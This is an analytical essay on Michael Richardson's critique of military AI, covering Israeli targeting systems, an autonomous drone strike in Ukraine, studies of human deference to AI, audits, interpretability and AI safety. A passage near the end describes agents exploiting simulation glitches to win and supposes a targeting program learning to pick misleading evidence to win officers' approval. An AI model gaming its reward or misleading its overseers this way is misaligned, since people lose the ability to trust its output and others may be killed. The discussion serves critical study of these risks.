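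Richardson's main military examples are two Israeli systems that recommend targets in Gaza, Gospel for buildings and Lavender for people. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from an April 2024 report in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system scored people by their resemblance to known militants and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000. Officers often spent about twenty seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that roughly one in ten markings was wrong. At that rate, about 3,700 people on the full list would have been marked by mistake. The officers also said that the army would accept fifteen or twenty civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and more than a hundred in a strike on a senior commander.

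The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently. Human Rights Watch later judged that the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The numbers still depend on unnamed officers, and more than two years afterwards the legal scholar Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, gives the 37,000 as a reported figure.

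If the officers' account is right, they followed Lavender far more closely than American judges followed their risk tools. The reason may be army policy rather than trust in technology. The officers told +972 that the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring thorough checks, and twenty seconds leaves no time for judgement. Richardson quotes one officer describing automated tracking that alerted the air force when a marked man came home. The officer said of the people on the lists, "We didn't go through them one by one." Training people to be more sceptical of computers would not change a policy of not checking.

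Data can also be lethal without any learned prejudice. On 28 February 2026, an American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 156 people, most of them children. Moffett recounts that a US inquiry found the school was still recorded as part of a neighbouring military compound, though the two had been separate for years. Officials blamed the outdated record, not the technology. But software that speeds up targeting leaves people less time to notice that a record is out of date.

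### Whether a person in the loop helps

Recent experiments have produced mixed results on how readily people defer to AI. In the one closest to Richardson's concern, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown images and to decide whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. When it disagreed, most people changed their minds, and their performance dropped sharply. The volunteers were not soldiers and nobody was in danger, but the result is what Richardson would predict. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat wary of it, those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more.

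Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) examined official decisions in the Netherlands. In three experiments, one of them with civil servants, people were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than to follow a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used to check childcare benefits, which may have made them cautious. Together, the experiments suggest that over-trust is a real danger when people are unsure and have little else to go on, but that it is not inevitable.

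None of this helps when nobody is there to approve the attack. Richardson said in 2024 that military AI systems "almost always have humans somewhere in the loop". On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed into a wall in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a nineteen-year-old student, and two others. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report, is based on accounts from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. People had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was near, it selected its own target, most likely the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. Similar drones had no antennas and carried a small computer that Nvidia identified from photographs as its own.

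Ukrainian officials have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but the hardware supports their account. People chose the petrol station, so the machine did not select its victims from the whole city. It was not aiming at the three people it killed, and an older drone might also have hit the wall. The case is therefore weaker evidence of a machine deciding whom to kill than the headline suggests. It does show that an army will use a weapon in a place full of civilians with nobody supervising its final approach.

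It may not have been the first such weapon to kill. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a Ukrainian manufacturer has confirmed that autonomous drones killed two Russian soldiers in a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Some experts quoted by Kramer favour more autonomy, arguing that a weapon that can recognise what it is about to hit is safer than a shell that cannot. That argument assumes someone has trained the weapon to avoid civilians. Local air defence officials say these drones were aimed at petrol stations and recruitment centres.

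### What ADM+S studies

ADM+S, the research centre where Richardson works, mostly studies automated decisions in civilian areas (news and media, transport, health and social services). Its stated aim is to make these decisions responsible, ethical and inclusive, which implies that some automation is worth having. This is a more hopeful starting point than Richardson takes in his talk, which calls for resistance to military AI.

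His own project there sits between the two. ADM+S's *Automation and Public Space* describes a study, begun in 2022, of how sensors and simulations change public places. A delivery drone, for example, needs a detailed model of the streets it flies over, and a city may later alter its streets or airspace to suit the drones. The project also covers crowd surveillance and digital twins, which are computer models of real places that sensors keep up to date. Some of these technologies are developed in close connection with the defence industry, and the researchers ask how military priorities shape them.

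The findings the centre has announced so far are brief. *New ADM+S Project Film* (Campbell, 2024) reports the team's warning that police may present predictive crowd-management tools as neutral even when the training data contains discrimination. The warning supports Richardson's account of skewed data but does not measure the effect. The findings on drone delivery are more favourable to automation. People in the project's trial area called drone delivery a convenient answer to congestion, unsafe roads and poor public transport. The researchers took the convenience seriously but also asked what the companies are really investing in if their market depends on those problems continuing.

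## How the critique relates to AI ethics and AI safety

Researchers at ADM+S work largely within AI ethics, the study of whether AI systems are fair, who is responsible for them and how they affect society. Richardson shares the field's concern about discrimination, but he doubts that companies will do much about it and asks whether some systems should exist. He has said far less about AI safety, research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including systems that pursue goals nobody intended.

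### Ethics boards and audits

In *Nonhuman Witnessing*, Richardson credits critics of biased software with real influence. He mentions Safiya Noble, who searched Google for "black girls" and found pornography, and Joy Buolamwini, who exposed bias in facial recognition. He also says Australian campaigners, led by the journalist Asher Wolf, forced the government to abandon Robodebt.

Technology companies responded to such criticism by creating ethics boards, appointing bias engineers and inviting outside research. Richardson thinks these measures are often "mere fig leaves", which companies drop once they become uncomfortable. His main example is Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru from its Ethical AI team after she refused to withdraw a paper on the ethical and ecological costs of large language models. One dismissal is weak evidence about a whole industry. He also makes the more general complaint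 that companies rarely ask whether they should build a system at all. A bias engineer can compare a product's error rates for different groups, but usually has no power to cancel the product.

Audits have nevertheless reduced some of the errors that Richardson's critics exposed. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Microsoft's program had misclassified about 21 per cent of darker-skinned women in Buolamwini's original audit, but misclassified fewer than 2 per cent in the later one. Amazon's program, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31 per cent. The contrast suggests that public embarrassment, and not just general technical progress, helped reduce Microsoft's errors.

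Legal action has also changed one of Richardson's examples, housing adverts on Facebook. In 2019 the company settled with fair-housing groups and agreed to stop housing advertisers from targeting people by zip code, age or gender. The US Justice Department then alleged that Facebook's software still discriminated in selecting who saw each advert. In a 2022 settlement, Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to build a system to make each housing advert's audience more closely match the mix of people eligible to see it. This went well beyond an ethics board because a court could enforce the settlement, although we can't tell from it how many people found a home as a result.

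Richardson could accept both cases and still object to facial recognition, which he notes has been compared to plutonium. If the police use it to track people, recognising darker-skinned women more accurately also makes them easier to track. Removing bias is clearly good when the software gives people access to something they want, such as a flat, but the benefit is doubtful when they would rather not be recognised at all.

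### Transparency and the black box

Many people in AI ethics want algorithms to be transparent, so that anyone affected by a decision can find out how the software reached it. Richardson does not rely on transparency. He follows Louise Amoore, who argues that neither people nor algorithms can fully account for themselves. A judge who raises a defendant's bail can give reasons, but may not know that prejudice or a bad night's sleep also influenced the decision. Amoore's ethics therefore begins with "the opacity, partiality, and illegibility" of every account, human or algorithmic.

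Richardson connects this with the Martinican philosopher Édouard Glissant, who defended a right to opacity. Glissant, writing about the legacy of slavery and colonial rule, thought people could live together and understand one another without having to make themselves fully legible on someone else's terms.

This principle is attractive for people, since opacity can protect a community from a powerful state, but it is odd for targeting software, where an opaque target list protects the state. Richardson recognises the difficulty. In Policy Prompt's *In Our Computational World, What Do We Know?*, a podcast interview about his book, he asked whether AI systems should have a right to opacity and said, "I don't have a good answer for that". One possible answer is to reserve the right for people and deny it to institutions that hold power over them. Glissant's reasons for opacity don't seem to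 require more than that.

Transparency about results can also be useful when nobody understands the software. ProPublica's reporters did not need to see inside COMPAS because they could compare its scores with later arrests. Families in Gaza have no comparable records. If an army published how often its targeting software was wrong, outsiders could judge the software without knowing how it worked.

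Richardson also thinks the technology makes full transparency impossible. In his 2024 talk, he called neural networks "a technological black box that we humans can't open and understand". He went further on Policy Prompt, saying it was impossible to know why a machine learning system produced a specific outcome, because the answer lay in hidden layers and "no one can actually pull that back out".

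Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, contradicts Richardson's stronger claim. In *Nonhuman Witnessing*, he says that what happens in each layer of a convolutional network, the usual kind for recognising images, remains unknown. But in *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues had already traced how one such network detected cars by combining units that responded to windows, car bodies and wheels.

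Anthropic researchers did something similar with a language model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. Inside the model they found activity that represented Texas, an intermediate step that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced this activity with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. The experiment shows that the Texas step helped cause the answer. A plausible explanation written by the model could not have shown this. But the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

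Many neurons in these networks respond mainly to one thing, but many others respond to several unrelated things, which makes a network harder to interpret. Even a complete list of what each neuron does would fall far short of explaining a decision that involves many thousands of them. Richardson was wrong to say that nobody can recover the reasons for a particular output, but his weaker claim, that even the makers cannot explain these systems in detail, is still true of most outputs.

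For military AI, secrecy may be the greater obstacle. Interpretability researchers usually need access to a model's weights, and an army is unlikely to share these with the people it is targeting. Even a good explanation would not help much if an officer had only twenty seconds to read it.

Richardson also objects, in UNSW's *To navigate the modern world, we need to redefine what it means* (2024), that large-scale AI "needs everything to become computable" and so misses much of a richly textured world. No advance in interpretability would remove this objection. Even if researchers could explain every step by which a drone's software counted mourners as possible targets, the software would still have failed to recognize that they were at a funeral.

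### AI safety and the aims of operators

Richardson says little directly about AI safety. The introduction to *Nonhuman Witnessing* lists "AI takeovers" among popular stories about the end of the world, alongside asteroid strikes and bioengineered disasters. He then cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others now dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation. On this view, colonised peoples have been living after the end of their worlds for centuries.

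In his talk, Richardson contrasts imagined machines with existing ones, asking the audience to consider that the future of war might already be here and look like a laptop, working "more like ChatGPT than the Terminator". His emphasis seems to have changed little since. The description of the podcast episode *Witnessing, with Michael Richardson* (2025) presents his book as a response to endless war, ecological catastrophe and "technological capture".

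None of this is an argument that an AI takeover is unlikely. The same list of stories includes asteroid strikes, which do happen. Richardson takes forecasts of climate catastrophe seriously, so he cannot object in principle to worrying about disasters that have not fully arrived. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) calls both climate change and AI civilisation-scale risks, and complains that the world has built a vast response to climate change while barely taking the danger from AI seriously. The Ethics Centre published Chatonsky's article and also presented the festival at which Richardson spoke.

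Other Australians have argued for paying attention to extinction. In The Conversation, the computing researcher Niusha Shafiabady argues that AI poses an existential threat because more capable systems make large-scale misuse more likely and can erode human control. Andrew Leigh, in a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), says markets and governments are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction, because future generations would gain most from prevention but cannot pay for it, and because every country can benefit from another's efforts. Richardson's point about colonised peoples does not rebut these arguments, but it does show that a society can treat catastrophe as a future possibility only if it forgets the people who have already suffered it.

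His cases also suggest an argument against relying on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the aims people intend. Richardson does not make this argument himself. Most of the systems he describes roughly served their operators' aims. If the Israeli officers' account is right, the army wanted a long list of targets and Lavender supplied one. A perfectly accurate and obedient version would have made an important difference by sparing the people Lavender marked by mistake, but it would not have protected the families of junior militants, because the army had decided in advance how many civilian deaths it would accept.

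A safety researcher could agree but add that systems do not always serve their operators' aims. Richardson's own book describes an example, a simulation in which OpenAI trained software agents to play hide and seek. The training rewarded the agents for winning, and they found ways to win that nobody had planned, exploiting glitches in the simulated physics to fly through the air and throw objects out of the playing area. Richardson uses an animation of the simulation to discuss how researchers make machine learning visible, while a safety researcher would see a harmless case of a problem that can be dangerous.

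The same thing could happen with a targeting program. If engineers rewarded it whenever an officer approved its recommendation, it might learn to select evidence that gets its recommendations approved, even when that evidence is misleading. The officers would then kill people whom neither they nor their commanders had reason to target. Richardson's account of violence fits this case poorly, because he defines violence as purposive harm and no person would have the purpose that guided the selection. He would have to count the program's aim as a purpose, or look for one in the army's decision to use a program it could not control.

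An aligned system need not always obey. In the essay *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Arthur Holland Michel considers military systems that refuse instructions that conflict with a higher goal, much as a chatbot refuses to explain how to make mustard gas. A weapon might refuse to attack a hospital, for example. But an army would choose the higher goal, and an army that has decided to accept civilian deaths is unlikely to buy a weapon that would refuse to cause them.

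Richardson and safety researchers worry about different failures, but they share common ground on military AI. Richardson thanks Catherine Rhodes, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, for inviting him to speak there. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) examines AI-assisted decisions about whether to use military force at all, and two of its three authors work at the same centre. On Policy Prompt, Richardson praised the images in *Slaughterbots*, a Future of Life Institute film about tiny killer drones. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He said weapons like those in the film should concern us, though autonomy had already arrived in less visible forms.

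In the same interview, he distinguished a system's intelligence from its autonomy and suggested that autonomy was the more immediate issue. A simple program with permission to fire a weapon can kill someone directly, which a much more intelligent program without access to weapons cannot do. Safety researchers have a similar reason to restrict what AI systems may do without approval. Both sides also need the person giving approval to consider the decision rather than just click a button. Richardson added that military strategists are often among those most concerned about lethal autonomous weapons, since they would have to decide whether to use them.

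### Refusal and the tear-gas detector

Richardson's main remedy is refusal. *Nonhuman Witnessing* ends by calling for the "active refusal" of worlds built on military, algorithmic and ecological violence, but offers "no white paper or policy guidance". In the talk, which is more practical, Richardson asks for "a collective resistance to AI technologies, especially at war", and tells people to expose the dangers, demand more from their leaders and make AI an election issue. He was less hopeful in UNSW's *Are lethal autonomous weapons the future of warfare?* (2020), where he thought it "very possible that we can't put the genie back in the bottle".

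Richardson told the audience that Australian universities are short of money and that some of them, "including mine", do research that helps military AI advance. Two years later, Jabri Markwell (2026), in *UNSW funded to develop voice command for AI robots*, reported a government grant of A$1.68 million to Breaker Industries, which will work with Richardson's employer, UNSW, and the Australian arm of the weapons maker Rheinmetall. According to Jabri Markwell's headline, the robots will target and kill. The project's official title, "Voice Command AI for Autonomous Systems", does not show whether this is true, because voice commands could direct a rescue drone as well as an armed one.

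Anyone who wants to refuse military AI therefore has to say what falls under it. Wood et al. complain that debates often discuss "AI" in general and pay little attention to the variety of systems the word covers. Richardson's talk is open to this criticism, since it moves from Netflix recommendations to Lavender in a few minutes. The comparison helps an audience see that the two share a statistical method, but it does little to help a university decide which contracts to turn down.

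He also accepts that AI can be used against states and companies. His main example is *Triple Chaser*, a 2019 project by Forensic Architecture, a London research agency that investigates state and corporate violence. The agency trained software to find one make of tear-gas canister in photographs. The manufacturer, Safariland, belonged to Warren Kanders, the vice chairman of New York's Whitney Museum, and its gas had been used against protesters at the US–Mexican border. Forensic Architecture showed the work at the museum's biennial.

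The investigators had far too few photographs to train a model. They obtained detailed video of used canisters from activists, built digital copies, and used video game software to place them against thousands of backgrounds, from abstract patterns to realistic streets. Because the computer had placed each canister, it could label the images automatically. In his Circus Bazaar essay *Witnessing Algorithms and the Paradox of Synthetic Media*, Richardson says that the trained network could identify a canister from a partial view with high accuracy, though he gives no figure. He calls scepticism about the liberating potential of machine learning "deeply warranted", but sees a "strategic imperative" to ask how such systems can work for people.

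*Triple Chaser* depended on synthetic data, although Richardson asks in the talk how anyone can trust life-or-death tools that armies have trained on such data. There are good reasons to treat the two uses differently. A canister has a fixed shape that a designer can copy, whereas nobody can make a reliable model of what a dangerous person looks like. If the canister detector makes a mistake, an investigator wastes a few minutes on the wrong photograph. Richardson can consistently accept one use and reject the other, provided he objects to what people do with machine learning and not to statistical knowledge as such. He blurs that distinction in some of his broader remarks about numbers always impoverishing the world.

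Making the tools public helps activists who could never afford to build them, but it creates a harder problem because those activists can't control who uses the tools next. Forensic Architecture has released its code and image sets, and Richardson notes that the group has since used machine learning to identify Russian tanks in Ukraine. With some changes, an artillery crew could use the same kind of software to find tanks to fire on.

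The Whitney dispute is better evidence for refusal than for the detector. By Richardson's account, Kanders resigned after eight artists withdrew from the exhibition, and he later announced that Safariland would sell its tear-gas division. Forensic Architecture had originally chosen to stay in the show. Its film may have added to the pressure, but the museum could not easily ignore artists who were withdrawing their work. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven had much less effect. The Pentagon found other companies, and Maven kept growing. Refusal seems to work best when the institution needs the people who refuse and cannot easily replace them.

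### Rules for autonomous weapons

An international agreement might succeed where one company's refusal failed, because it would bind the company's competitors too. Moffett recounts that in August 2026 the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that the world was close to a "moral red line", the autonomous targeting of people. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014, and a group of governmental experts first met to discuss them in 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block agreement there on a binding treaty. The United States and Russia have resisted one.

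Elke Schwarz, a political theorist and vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, doubts that legal compliance should be the main test. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she argues that talk of "responsible AI" risks hollowing out ethical thought because it focuses on what the laws of war require of a system. An attack can be lawful and still be wrong. She wants people to ask whether what they are doing now will lead to a more violent future. Richardson's distrust of ethics boards is similar, but Schwarz explains more precisely how a sincere effort at responsibility can fail. Engineers and lawyers can satisfy every item on a list without considering whether the army should have the weapon.

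The philosopher Robert Sparrow has called for a ban on autonomous weapons. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he says that more and more targeting decisions will pass to machines "unless people band together to stop it". He shares Richardson's belief in collective action but pays closer attention to which weapons a ban should cover. Some anti-tank mines can already tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and Sparrow finds it hard to worry much about them. The Israeli Harpy has long been able to find its own target, circling until it detects an air defence radar and then crashing into it. Sparrow is not sure that the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was fully autonomous, since people had chosen the petrol station and the type of object to attack.

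Sparrow gives the standard definition of an autonomous weapon, which depends on the lack of human oversight. Rules based on this definition could restrict future drones like the Russian petrol-station drone, but they might not apply to Lavender if an officer approved each name.
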